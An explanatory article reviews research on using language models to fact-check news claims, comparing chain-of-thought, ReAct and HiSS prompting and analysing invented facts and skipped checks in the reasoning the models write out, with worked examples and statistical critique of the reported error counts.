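# Invented Facts and Skipped Checks When Language Models Verify News Claims by Chain-of-Thought or ReAct Prompting

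## Checking a news claim with a language model

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether statements of fact, called claims, are true. Claims are usually a sentence or two long and mostly come from speeches, articles and social media posts. In the early 2020s researchers began to try large language models for this task. These programs learn from a very large body of text to predict the next word, which lets them write an answer to almost any request. The user gives the model a claim, and the model returns a verdict such as true, half-true or false. The user can also have the model write out its reasoning first, so that a reader can look for where it went wrong.

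Zhang and Gao (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, checked news claims with a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed. To their surprise, the model judged claims less well when it wrote out its reasoning than when it gave only a verdict. They attributed this to the model making up facts and leaving parts of the claim unchecked.

### What a verdict is

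The verdicts that researchers treat as correct usually come from professional fact-checkers. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) defines the six ratings used by PolitiFact, an American site that rates political claims. A True statement is accurate and omits nothing significant. A Mostly True statement needs clarification. A Half True statement is partly accurate but omits important details or takes something out of context. A Mostly False statement contains some truth but ignores critical facts. A False statement is inaccurate, and a Pants on Fire statement is both inaccurate and ridiculous. A reporter recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides. The editors consider the exact wording, what the speaker said before and after, and what anyone could have known at the time. Snopes, another fact-checking site, also rates the specific wording of a claim. According to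 its *Fact Check Ratings*, it uses more labels than true and false because a one-word judgement on a nuanced topic can itself mislead.

One contrary fact is often enough to show that a claim is false. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) gives the example of Nancy Pelosi, who said on television that under the health care law everybody would have lower rates, better care and better access. PolitiFact rated this False because she had said "everybody," and the study her own staff cited suggested that some people would pay more.

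Half-true claims are harder to check than plainly false ones because the checker needs more facts. Senator Bernie Sanders said on CNN that 85 million Americans have no health insurance. The number comes from a Commonwealth Fund survey, but it counts people with inadequate insurance as well as people with none. A checker who stops at the survey will call the claim true, while one who finds only a count of the uninsured will call it false. To reach half-true, the checker has to find the source of the number, notice what it counts, and decide how much the omission matters. PolitiFact has no formula for that last step. Its editors look at the pieces of a compound claim and then rate the whole, so even a checker with all the facts has to use judgement to separate half-true from the neighbouring ratings.

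### The datasets

Researchers test fact-checking systems on datasets of claims labeled with the correct verdicts. One of the larger datasets is FEVER, with 185,445 claims. To build it, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators turn Wikipedia sentences into short claims and then alter them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one person for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then marked each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". They followed strict rules. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships, so the correct label is "not enough info". FEVER has no label for partly true claims, and its claims do not much resemble news.

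LIAR consists of real political statements that Wang took from PolitiFact. Wang kept the site's six ratings, including "barely-true", which PolitiFact now calls Mostly False. The site changed the name after readers complained. Selby reported for PolitiFact Texas that one reader objected that "Barely True means that it is true." Scores on LIAR are low because it has six labels, and neighbouring ones are close in meaning. Wang's best system in 2017 labelled 27.4% of the test claims correctly, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common label.

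Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*, produced a slightly smaller version of LIAR with news reports attached to each claim. The 1,251 test claims that Zhang and Gao used match that version (Wang's original test set had 1,283). The same team built RAWFC from Snopes fact-checks and reduced the site's many ratings to true, half and false. Their "half" class combines two rather different ratings, "mixture" for claims that were checked and found partly wrong and "unproven" for claims that nobody has been able to settle.

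Neither LIAR nor RAWFC has a label for abstention (the verdict "not enough information"), so a model with no information about a claim still has to pick a label that asserts something. On RAWFC, it could pick "half" and would sometimes be right for the wrong reason.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) does have such a label. Its fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. The second kind is close to PolitiFact's Half True. The dataset contains real claims from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each check into questions, with answers from web pages, and a second annotator then gave a verdict after seeing only the claim, questions and answers. If the two verdicts differed, the claim went through the process again, and the team dropped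 it if they still differed.

| Dataset | Origin of the claims | Claims in all | Verdicts | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Altered Wikipedia sentences | 185,445 | Supported, refuted, not enough info | 9,999, in three equal classes |
| LIAR | PolitiFact | 12,836 (12,590 in the later version) | True, mostly-true, half-true, barely-true, false, pants-fire | 1,251, of which only 86 are pants-fire |
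| RAWFC | Snopes | 2,012 | True, half, false | 200, with 66 or 67 in each class |
| AVeriTeC | 50 fact-checking organisations | 4,568 | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 1,000, of which 62% are refuted |

People do not fully agree on these labels either. Fleiss's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It was 0.68 on FEVER and 0.50 on AVeriTeC. Some of the gap comes from AVeriTeC's uneven classes, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues prefer a variant of the measure that allows for this and gives 0.62. Still, no system should be expected to match every label on real claims.

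FEVER and AVeriTeC are both still in use. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) drew its 293 test claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER and a sequel to FEVER with deliberately tricky claims. AVeriTeC has been used in two public competitions, the second in 2025, in which a correct verdict earned credit only if the system had also found good enough evidence, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes. Systems still have difficulty with the verdicts between supported and refuted. According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), no system in the second competition scored above 0.1 on the not-enough-evidence and conflicting classes. Each class makes up only about 6% of the test claims, so a system can nearly ignore both and still do well overall. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language models acting as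 judges also under-used such verdicts, even though their instructions allowed them.

### Four ways to ask

The four prompting methods differ in what the model reads and writes. All of them begin with demonstrations, which are solved examples that show what form the answer should take. The model imitates them without further training. Zhang and Gao tried one, two, four, six and eight demonstrations per prompt and chose four, which performed best on a set of claims reserved for such choices.

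Zhang and Gao's four demonstrations for LIAR are labeled mostly-true, half-true, pants-fire and barely-true, so the prompt has no solved example labeled true or false. They write that they picked the demonstrations at random from the training set, but one is about the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law, and LIAR came out in 2017, so at least that one must have come from somewhere else. This probably matters little for comparing the methods, since all of them used the same examples.

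In standard prompting, the model reads the demonstrations, the list of labels and the claim, and writes only a label. Zhang and Gao left standard prompting out of their error analysis because it produces no reasoning to inspect. A model prompted this way may base its verdict on false information or overlook half the claim, but the label alone would not reveal the error.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting puts a few sentences of reasoning between the claim and the label in each demonstration. In the Sanders demonstration, one of the four, the reasoning is that Sanders cited the survey accurately but left out that the figure includes the underinsured. Given a new claim, the model writes similar reasoning and then a label, in one pass. It can't consult any sources, so every fact in the reasoning comes from what the model retained from training.

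A third way is CoT with one search. A program enters the claim word for word into a search engine and adds the results to the prompt. The model then reasons and gives a label as before. It cannot change the query, even if the claim's wording is a poor search phrase. Zhang and Gao removed results whose web addresses pointed to fact-checks, because the model could have copied the published verdicts.

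ReAct prompting lets the model write its own queries. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had the model write a thought and then an action, such as a search for a named person. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes its next thought. This repeats until the model issues an action that ends the task with an answer, which for a news claim is a verdict.

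Yao and colleagues let Google's PaLM-540B model search Wikipedia. They tested it on FEVER, where it received each claim without evidence, and on HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a set of 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one document. Zhang and Gao applied the format to news claims and connected it to Google Search.

The model's output also depends on how the program chooses each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, which produces different text on each run. Zhang and Gao used greedy decoding and stored the search results so that the same query always returned the same text. This makes their experiment easier to repeat,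 but each method had only one attempt at each claim, so the scores do not measure how often a second attempt would have ended in a different verdict.

### Precision, recall and macro F1

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, but a system can raise its accuracy by favouring the largest class. A program that answered "refuted" to every claim in AVeriTeC's test set would be right 62% of the time. Most of this research therefore scores each class separately and averages the results.

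Two numbers describe how well a system handles a class. Precision is the share of the system's "half" verdicts, say, that are correct. Recall is the share of the claims that really are half-true that the system labels "half". F1 combines the two, with $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A system cannot get a high F1 on a label by assigning it only to the few claims it is surest about, or by assigning it to every claim.

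Suppose a model judges 30 claims, ten from each of three classes, and is reluctant to answer "half":

| Correct verdict | Model's verdict: true | Model's verdict: half | Model's verdict: false | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (10 claims) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Half (10 claims) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| False (10 claims) | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 8/16 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 9/12 = 0.75 | |

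The F1 scores for the three classes are 0.62, 0.33 and 0.82. Macro F1 is usually their plain average, here 0.589, or 58.9 on the scale of 0 to 100. Every class has equal weight however many claims it contains. (The program that always answers "refuted" would get a macro F1 of about 19 on AVeriTeC, with a score of zero for each of the three classes it never uses.)

Zhang and Gao instead average precision and recall over the classes first, then compute F1 from the two averages. In the example, the averages are 0.75 and 0.633, which give a score of 68.7, almost ten points higher for the same verdicts. Averaging first can never give a lower score, because the harmonic mean is a concave function. The two methods agree only when the ratio of precision to recall is the same in every class.

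The example exaggerates the gap, but real scores differ too. Yang and colleagues, who made RAWFC, report a macro F1 of 18.43 on LIAR for DeClarE, a neural network from 2018. Zhang and Gao take its precision and recall from that paper and get 21.7. The order of systems can also change. Two other early networks, one convolutional and one recurrent, swap places on LIAR between the two papers. Zhang and Gao's figures therefore should not be compared with macro F1 scores from papers that average the class scores, and a lead of a point or less within their own table means little.

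Macro F1 measures the accuracy of verdicts, but the two failures occur in the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its verdict, including any searches and their results. A fact hallucination is a statement of fact in the trace that the model made up, with no support from the evidence or established knowledge. An omitted step, which Zhang and Gao call "omission of necessary thoughts", is a point of the claim that the model needed to check but did not check in the trace.

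## What the two failures look like in a reasoning trace

Both failures appear in two examples from Zhang and Gao's paper. PolitiFact had already checked the claims in both, so a reader can compare the model's reasoning with what a reporter found.

### The war claim

In June 2016, Priorities USA Action, a political group supporting Hillary Clinton, released a television ad that led to the claim that Donald Trump had said he loved war, "including with nukes." Carroll (2016), in *Super PAC ad says Trump likes war, even nuclear*, found that the ad joined two remarks Trump made almost five months apart. In a speech in Iowa in November 2015, Trump said he loved war "in a certain way," but only when the United States wins. The words about nukes come from a Fox News interview the following April, in which Trump suggested that Japan might be better off with nuclear weapons. PolitiFact rated the claim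 Half True.

With CoT prompting, the model wrote one sentence of reasoning, which said that during his presidency Trump "gave speeches proclaiming his love for war." The model labeled the claim true.

The model invented the speeches. Trump made the real remark as a candidate, more than a year before he took office, and it was a brief aside in a 90-minute speech. An ad from June 2016 can't have been quoting speeches from his presidency. The model also gave no date, place or wording that a reader could look up.

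The sentence doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so it skips a necessary check. The claim puts "including with nukes" in quotation marks, so a checker has to find where Trump said those words and what he was talking about. A complete example in the prompt evidently didn't prevent this omission, because the demonstration that Zhang and Gao print beside this trace covers its whole claim. That claim is about a professor arrested for hiding funds from a Chinese lab tied to the coronavirus, and the reasoning addresses both the funds and the supposed tie to the virus.

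The omission was probably a more serious error than the invention. If the model had recalled the Iowa speech correctly but still ignored the nukes, it would have had a real quotation for the first half of the claim and no reason to answer anything but "true".

### The spending claim

The other example comes from a pie chart, circulated on Facebook in August 2015, that showed 57 percent of federal spending going to the military and 1 percent to food and agriculture, including food stamps. Jacobson (2015), in *Pie chart of 'federal spending' circulating on the Internet is misleading*, found that the figures roughly fit discretionary spending, which Congress sets through annual appropriations and which makes up about a third of the budget. The chart leaves out mandatory spending, such as Social Security, Medicare and food stamps themselves.

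| Category | Chart | Share of discretionary spending, 2015 | Share of all spending, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military, including homeland security | 57% | 54% | 16% |
| Food and agriculture | 1% | 2% | 4% |

PolitiFact rated the claim False. Zhang and Gao show what the model wrote about it under four prompting methods. With standard prompting, the model answered only "True."

With CoT, the model first cited the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget for Congress, as saying that the government spent $4.1 trillion. It then wrote that 57 percent of this went to the military and 1 percent to food and agriculture, and concluded that the claim was true.

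The total is a real CBO figure from the office's summary of the 2018 budget (Angres and Salazar, 2019). The two percentages come from the claim, but the model repeated them as if the CBO had reported them. They cannot be right for that budget, because 57 percent of $4.1 trillion is about $2.3 trillion, and all discretionary spending, the part of the budget that funds the military, came to $1.3 trillion. When Representative Ilhan Omar made a similar claim in 2019, PolitiFact put defense at $623 billion of the same total, or 15 percent.

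Zhang and Gao's appendix describes CoT's final prediction in this trace as correct, but the accompanying table gives the prediction as "true" for a claim whose reference verdict is false. The table is more likely to be right, because the printed reasoning leads to "true". The trace contains both failures either way, but someone who read only the appendix would think they had not made the verdict wrong.

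With ReAct, the model searched for "federal spending breakdown" and received a truncated snippet that put federal spending at 25% of GDP. The model wrote that this "contradicts the claim" and stopped with a verdict of false.

That verdict is right, but the snippet has no bearing on either figure. Federal spending could equal 25% of GDP whether the military received 57% of it or 16%. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a language model write out its encyclopedic knowledge and then checks the results, has a rule against this mistake. Its checking prompt allows "refuted" only when evidence contradicts a statement and requires "insufficient" when the evidence doesn't address it. LIAR has no "insufficient" label, but the model could have searched again or written that the search was inconclusive.

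It is hard to tell where the verdict "false" came from. The model may have known something about the budget, although it answered "true" with both standard prompting and CoT. An error analysis of only wrong verdicts would miss this trace.

Zhang and Gao's own method, HiSS, splits a claim into subclaims and checks each one with questions. Here the model checked the two percentages separately. It appears from the trace to have used memory for the defense share, which it put at about one-sixth of federal spending. It searched for the food and agriculture share and found that the Agriculture Department's food programs took about 5 percent. Both numbers are far from the chart's, and the model labeled the claim false. This is the only one of the four outputs that gives a good reason to reject the claim.

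Even so, the model did not check which year the numbers described. The search result puts spending on food programs at $182.5 billion, which the USDA Economic Research Service reports as a pandemic-era record for fiscal 2021, six years after the chart appeared. The 5 percent may come from yet another year, because if $182.5 billion were 5 percent of the budget, the whole budget would be $3.65 trillion, less than the government spent in 2018. The model also did not check what the chart counted as federal spending, which is the main point of Jacobson's article.

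### Inventing, misreading and inferring too much

These traces contain several kinds of error, and not all of them are fact hallucinations or omitted steps.

| Error | What happens in the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The model states a fact that neither the evidence nor established knowledge supports | Trump's speeches about war as president |
| Misread source | The model has a source and misstates its content | Writing that the GDP snippet contradicts the claim |
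| Unsupported inference | The model draws a conclusion that does not follow from its facts | Concluding from an irrelevant snippet that the claim is false |
| Skipped explicit point | The model does not check something the claim states outright | "Including with nukes" |
| Skipped implicit point | The model does not check something unstated on which the verdict depends | What "federal spending" includes |

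The term "fact hallucination" covers only invented facts. This matters when choosing a remedy, because a search can supply a missing fact but cannot stop a model from misreading the results.

Later studies categorize these failures differently. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) uses the category "hallucinated justification" for confident reasoning that the document does not support, which could cover an invented fact, a misreading or a bad inference. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) separately assesses whether a trace's reasoning fits the verdict and whether each step is sound. CoT's reasoning on the spending claim fits its verdict, since the claim would be true if the CBO had reported those percentages, but the step that supplies the percentages is unsound.

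Researchers also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. The terms come from work on summaries, where *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts content as hallucinated if the source document does not support it. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the document, and an extrinsic one adds information that is not in it. ReAct's misreading of the snippet is intrinsic. CoT's invented speeches are extrinsic, since the model had no document about Trump to misrepresent.

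Zhang and Gao equate fact hallucination both with extrinsic hallucination, which they define as content that cannot be verified from the given source, and with content that conflicts with established world knowledge. These are different tests, because a statement can be unverifiable without being false.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination differently, as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data. A statement that any part of that data supports does not count. By this standard, a model trained before the Paris Olympics that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games is out of date but not hallucinating. In the case of the spending claim, the pie chart had been online for years and may well have been in GPT-3.5's training data, so "57 percent" might not count as a hallucination either. This standard might suit someone studying how models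 learn, but Zhang and Gao's is more useful to a reader of a fact-check, who needs to know whether the statement has support.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to make such choices explicit. An evaluator first specifies a reference $W$, such as a document or a database, and a policy $P$ for deciding which source wins when sources conflict. Let $C(y)$ be the set of factual statements in the model's output $y$, and let $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ be the status of statement $c$ given the input $x$, which can be true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if

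$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

An unknown statement is not a hallucination under this definition, so Trump's supposed speeches would count only if the reference were complete enough to rule them out. Under Zhang and Gao's definition, a claim counts if nothing supports it. ReAct's sentence about the snippet would count for Liu and colleagues because it misdescribes a text the model had just received. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

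### Explicit and implicit points

A trace can leave out a necessary step even if every sentence in it is true. Someone looking for omissions therefore needs a list of the points the model should have checked.

Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, built such lists for 1,200 PolitiFact claims. Annotators read each claim with PolitiFact's justification for its rating, then wrote the yes-or-no questions that the justification answered. Chen and colleagues sorted a sample of these into literal questions, which a person could write from the claim alone, and implied questions, which require further knowledge. On average, a claim had about two literal questions and one implied question.

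Most implied questions needed knowledge of the subject (39%) or of the claim's wider context (38%), such as the Japanese setting of Trump's nukes remark. Another 17% concerned what the speaker was hinting at. For example, a post that Nancy Pelosi bought Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order on electric vehicles suggests insider trading without mentioning it. The other 7% concerned the careful use of statistics, such as whether the country with the most gun deaths also has the highest rate. Knowing to ask whether "federal spending" means all federal spending takes some knowledge of budgets and some care with statistics.

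A trace can also mention a point that the model never checked. CoT's reasoning on the spending claim mentions food and agriculture, so a keyword search would find every part of the claim. But Zhang and Gao count the 1 percent figure as an omitted step because the model never verified it. They also mark the figure as a hallucination, so a single clause can contain both failures.

In that clause the two failures are closely linked. The model needed a figure from an outside source, did not have one, and used the claim's figure instead. Skipping the check left room for the invention, which then hid the omission, because a reader who sees the CBO's name will assume that someone looked the number up. The failures are less closely linked in the war trace. Asking for Trump's exact words and their date might have exposed the speeches as baseless, but the model could leave out the nuclear part without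 inventing anything. Asking more questions does not fully solve the problem, because a model may make up the answers when it lacks the background, as Zhang and Gao note.

### Cases on which annotators could disagree

The invented speeches have some basis in fact, since Trump did say in a speech that he loved war. One annotator could call the sentence an exaggeration of a real event, while another could call it an invention because the model got the period wrong and turned a single aside into several speeches. The second reading fits the definition better, because the model stated that particular speeches took place and nothing supports that.

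Conversely, an annotator who looks only at the trace could mark "one-sixth" in HiSS's answer about defense spending as unsupported, because the trace cites no source for it. But the whole answer matches CBO's *Defense and National Security* page word for word. HiSS is supposed to search only when the model's output expresses a lack of confidence, and here it expressed confidence. Either the model had memorised the page or the printed trace omits a search. The statement is not a fact hallucination in either case, because established knowledge supports it.

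It is harder to decide whether HiSS omitted a step on the spending claim. Chen and colleagues count a question as relevant if its answer should change a reader's belief about the claim. An annotator could argue that a question about the discretionary budget is relevant because the answer explains where the chart's numbers came from and makes the claim look less absurd. Another could reply that no further question was necessary, since the claim refers to federal spending without qualification and both figures are wrong for federal spending. PolitiFact knew about the discretionary figures and still rated the claim False. The omission seems to have left a gap in the explanation, but it did not affect the verdict.

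Professional fact-checkers differ over such points too. Carroll thought the ad's two clips were clearly separate, though their combination implied that Trump was a warmonger. FactCheck.org, in *Ad Suggests Trump Loves Nuclear War* (2016), wrote that viewers might not realise this. A spokesman for the ad's sponsor replied that the separation was obvious to anyone. Both articles also covered Trump's other remarks on using nuclear weapons, including his refusal to rule it out. An annotator who considers those remarks essential will find an omission in almost any short trace about this claim.

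When Chen and colleagues compared the questions that two trained annotators wrote for the same claims, an average of 18.4% of the questions had no equivalent in the other annotator's set. They regard this as high agreement, and it probably is for questions written independently, but it means that nearly one in five supposedly necessary points was missing from the other annotator's list. Judging finished explanations is no easier. Zhang and Gao had three people rate whether explanations for 34 claims missed any important points, and the raters' agreement was only 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Fleiss's kappa.

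## How often each failure was counted, and how far the counts can be trusted

Zhang and Gao counted the two failures in a small sample of wrong verdicts from a larger experiment on how well each prompting method labels claims. They used the counts to explain why some methods scored worse than others.

### The scores

Zhang and Gao ran every method on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, with four demonstrations, a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding) and stored search results.

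| Method | RAWFC precision | RAWFC recall | RAWFC F1 | LIAR precision | LIAR recall | LIAR F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 29.1 | 25.1 | 27.0 |
| CoT | 42.4 | 46.6 | 44.4 | 22.6 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| CoT with one search | 47.2 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 27.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |
| ReAct | 51.2 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 33.2 | 29.0 | 31.0 |
| HiSS | 53.4 | 54.4 | 53.9 | 46.8 | 31.3 | 37.5 |

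(The precision and recall for CoT on LIAR give an F1 of 23.4, so the printed 23.7 is probably a slip.)

CoT's F1 score was lower than standard prompting's by 4.1 points on RAWFC and 3.3 on LIAR. This result surprised Zhang and Gao, but the gap is smaller in recall. RAWFC's three classes are almost equal in size, so recall there is nearly the same as accuracy, and standard prompting got about 97 of the 200 claims right while CoT got about 93. A difference of four claims could easily be chance. On LIAR, recall differs by less than a point. Most of the gap in F1 comes from precision, which depends on how the model spreads its wrong verdicts over the labels. It seems safe to conclude that writing out its reasoning did not help text-davinci-003 with these claims. It may have done some harm, since CoT scored lower on both datasets, but this is less certain.

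Adding a single search raised CoT's score on both datasets. Zhang and Gao write that CoT with the search still scored below standard prompting, which is true on LIAR but not on RAWFC.

HiSS has the highest score on both datasets. On RAWFC it got about 109 claims right, 16 more than CoT. Its lead on LIAR is probably smaller than it looks. HiSS beats ReAct there by 6.5 points of F1 but only 2.3 points of recall, and the rest comes from a 13.6-point lead in precision. One label could account for most of that precision lead. If a model used one of the six labels only a few times and was always right, that label's precision would be 100, and raising one of six precisions from 33 to 100 adds 11 points to the average. Zhang and Gao don't report scores for individual labels, so we can't tell whether this happened. They report that HiSS did significantly better than CofCED, the strongest earlier system,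 but give no significance test between any two prompting methods.

### Forty wrong verdicts

Zhang and Gao read 40 randomly chosen RAWFC examples with wrong verdicts and recorded which of the two failures appeared in the traces. They did this for CoT, ReAct and HiSS. They report only rounded percentages, but with 40 examples, each percentage matches only one count.

| Failure | CoT | ReAct | HiSS |
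|---|---|---|---|
| Fact hallucination | 43% (17 of 40) | 28% (11 of 40) | 5% (2 of 40) |
| 95% interval | 29–58% | 16–43% | 1–17% |
| Omitted step | 60% (24 of 40) | 53% (21 of 40) | 13% (5 of 40) |
| 95% interval | 45–74% | 37–67% | 5–26% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, which give a range of plausible values for the true share when the sample is small. They are wide and do not appear in the paper.

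CoT and ReAct differ by only three traces on omitted steps. If the two methods omitted steps equally often, two samples of 40 would differ by at least that much about half the time. The methods differ by six traces on fact hallucination, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Zhang and Gao conclude that ReAct's searches reduce hallucination while omission remains a problem. That is a sensible account of how ReAct works, but these counts alone are weak evidence that the searches reduce hallucination. The counts for HiSS are much lower than the others on both failures, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

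It is not clear which 40 examples these were. The caption describes them as examples from RAWFC on which CoT, ReAct and HiSS "give incorrect verification results," which could mean a separate sample of 40 errors for each method or a single set of 40 claims that all three got wrong. Going by recall, CoT, ReAct and HiSS mislabelled about 107, 103 and 91 of the 200 test claims. If their mistakes were independent, all three would have mislabelled about 25 of the same claims. But they used the same model and probably made many of the same mistakes, so 40 or more shared errors would not be surprising.

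What the percentages describe depends on whether each method had its own sample of errors or all methods shared one set of claims. Separate samples would show each method's typical errors. A shared set would make the comparison between methods fairer, but it would contain only claims that even HiSS got wrong, so the percentages would describe unusually hard claims.

Many errors also involved neither failure. CoT's counts add up to 41 for 40 wrong verdicts, so at least one of its traces contains both failures, and between 0 and 16 of the verdicts involved neither. For ReAct, between 8 and 19 errors involved neither. For HiSS, at least 33 did, or more than 82% of its errors. Zhang and Gao write that they classified the errors into two categories, but they do not describe the errors that fit neither.

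Some of the rest may be errors that other researchers have listed. *R2VC* (2026) proposes many categories of fact-checking error, including invented intermediate facts, faulty comparisons of numbers or dates, outdated evidence and overconfidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) separates real model errors from annotation mistakes and debatable cases, and reports that the boundary between "refuted" and "not enough information" caused trouble on all four of its datasets. RAWFC puts unproven claims in its "half" class, so it may well have a similar problem.

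### How reliable the labels are

Zhang and Gao do not report how many people labelled the 40 examples or how often they agreed. The only agreement figures in the paper are for the separate ratings of explanation quality, and those were low. The description of Zhang and Gao's code repository, *HiSS* (2023), mentions the code and the two datasets but not the labelled traces, which others would need to check the labels.

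Judgements about whether a model's reasoning is correct are often unstable. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, two people judged each model's reasoning about a statement. When the team later checked for annotation errors, it revised 65 annotations out of 106 cases.

Omissions seem to be especially hard to spot. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral scenario with an image. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had edited the rest to contain an omission, a contradiction or a hallucination. Asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, participants answered yes for 66% of the hallucinations but only 39% of the omissions. (They also answered yes for 16% of the sound reasoning.)

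Zhang and Gao's annotators marked an omission in 60% of CoT's traces. Park and colleagues' participants found one in a smaller share, even when every trace had one, so Zhang and Gao's annotators must have looked harder or used a looser standard. When Park and colleagues had models look for omissions, the models caught 31% with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the error types, with the same rate of false alarms. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning. A count of omitted steps therefore depends a great deal on the instructions, and Zhang and Gao do not print theirs.

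The annotators could also tell from each trace's format which method had produced it. A HiSS trace looks thorough because it numbers its subclaims, and an annotator might stop looking for gaps once every item on the list has an answer. Still, only a very strong bias could account for the whole difference. For HiSS and ReAct to have omitted steps equally often, the annotators would have to have missed about three of every four omissions in the HiSS traces and none in the ReAct traces. HiSS probably does reduce both failures in the written traces, but exactly how much is uncertain.

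### From shares of errors to rates over all claims

The percentages are shares of wrong verdicts, and the methods did not produce equally many wrong verdicts. If each method had its own sample of 40 errors, a simple calculation corrects for this. With $R$ for recall on RAWFC, used here as accuracy, and $s$ for the share of errors that contain a failure, the rate over all claims is

$$(1-R)\times s.$$

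CoT gave the wrong verdict on 53.4% of the claims, and 60% of those errors had an omitted step in the trace, so about 32% of all claims had both a wrong verdict and an omitted step.

| Share of all RAWFC claims | CoT | ReAct | HiSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 47% | 49% | 54% |
| Wrong verdict, with an omitted step | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Wrong verdict, with a fact hallucination | 23% | 14% | 2% |
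| Wrong verdict, with neither failure | 0–21% | 10–24% | 38–40% |

(The two middle rows overlap, because one trace can contain both failures. Flawed traces that ended in a right verdict are missing from the table, since Zhang and Gao did not count them.)

Omissions were 26 points lower under HiSS than under CoT, and hallucinations about 20 points lower, but accuracy was only 8 points higher. At least 32% of claims had both a wrong verdict and a flawed trace under CoT, compared with at most 8% under HiSS. If removing the flaw had always corrected the verdict, and HiSS had introduced no new errors, accuracy would have risen by at least 24 points, to above 70%.

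Sampling error probably doesn't explain this. Even at the low end of the interval for CoT and the high end for HiSS, flawed wrong verdicts fall by about 9 points, slightly more than accuracy rises.

Most of the missing improvement is in the last row, where wrong verdicts with neither failure rose from at most 21% of claims under CoT to at least 38% under HiSS. Some of these may be HiSS traces with omissions that the annotators overlooked. Others may be new mistakes, since HiSS has more steps where something can go wrong. But the model would probably have got many of these claims wrong whether or not either failure occurred, because they were hard for another reason, such as a fine distinction between "half" and "false".

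If the 40 claims were a shared set, the conversion to rates is invalid, but the conclusion is similar. CoT's traces omitted a step on 24 of those claims, and at most seven of the HiSS traces contained either failure. So on at least 17 claims where CoT had omitted a step, HiSS avoided both failures and still gave the wrong verdict. These cases show that removing a flaw was not always enough, but not how often it fails to help, because choosing only claims that HiSS got wrong guarantees some cases like this.

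### Whether the flaw caused the wrong verdict

Zhang and Gao write that invented facts mislead the model's final prediction. The error table cannot establish this because it contains only wrong verdicts. If traces with right verdicts omitted steps just as often, then omissions would not explain why verdicts go wrong. ReAct's trace on the spending claim, which checked neither percentage and still ended in the right verdict, is a reminder that this is possible. (Yao and colleagues did examine right answers as well as wrong ones when they analysed traces on HotpotQA.)

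*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compares how often reasoning traces with and without false facts lead to right answers, though it uses short factual questions instead of news claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google reasoning model, answered 2,000 questions 100 times each without search. The same model then used web search to check the facts in each trace. On one set of questions, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

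Much of this gap probably comes from the questions themselves, because a model that knows little about a subject is more likely both to invent facts and to answer wrongly. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question, and a smaller gap remained. They plotted each question's success rate in traces with false facts against its rate in traces without them and fitted a line, whose slope was 0.84 for one set and 0.86 for the other. If false facts had no effect, the slope would be 1. But noise in the success rates also lowers the slope, and some of the rates may come from as few as ten traces, so the slopes are not conclusive.

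Their simulation of choosing among traces gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Expected accuracy on the two sets was 30.2% and 58.4% when only traces that recalled some facts were kept, and 31.3% and 59.8% when only those whose facts were all correct were kept. Avoiding false facts therefore raised expected accuracy by a little over one percentage point, far less than the raw gap.

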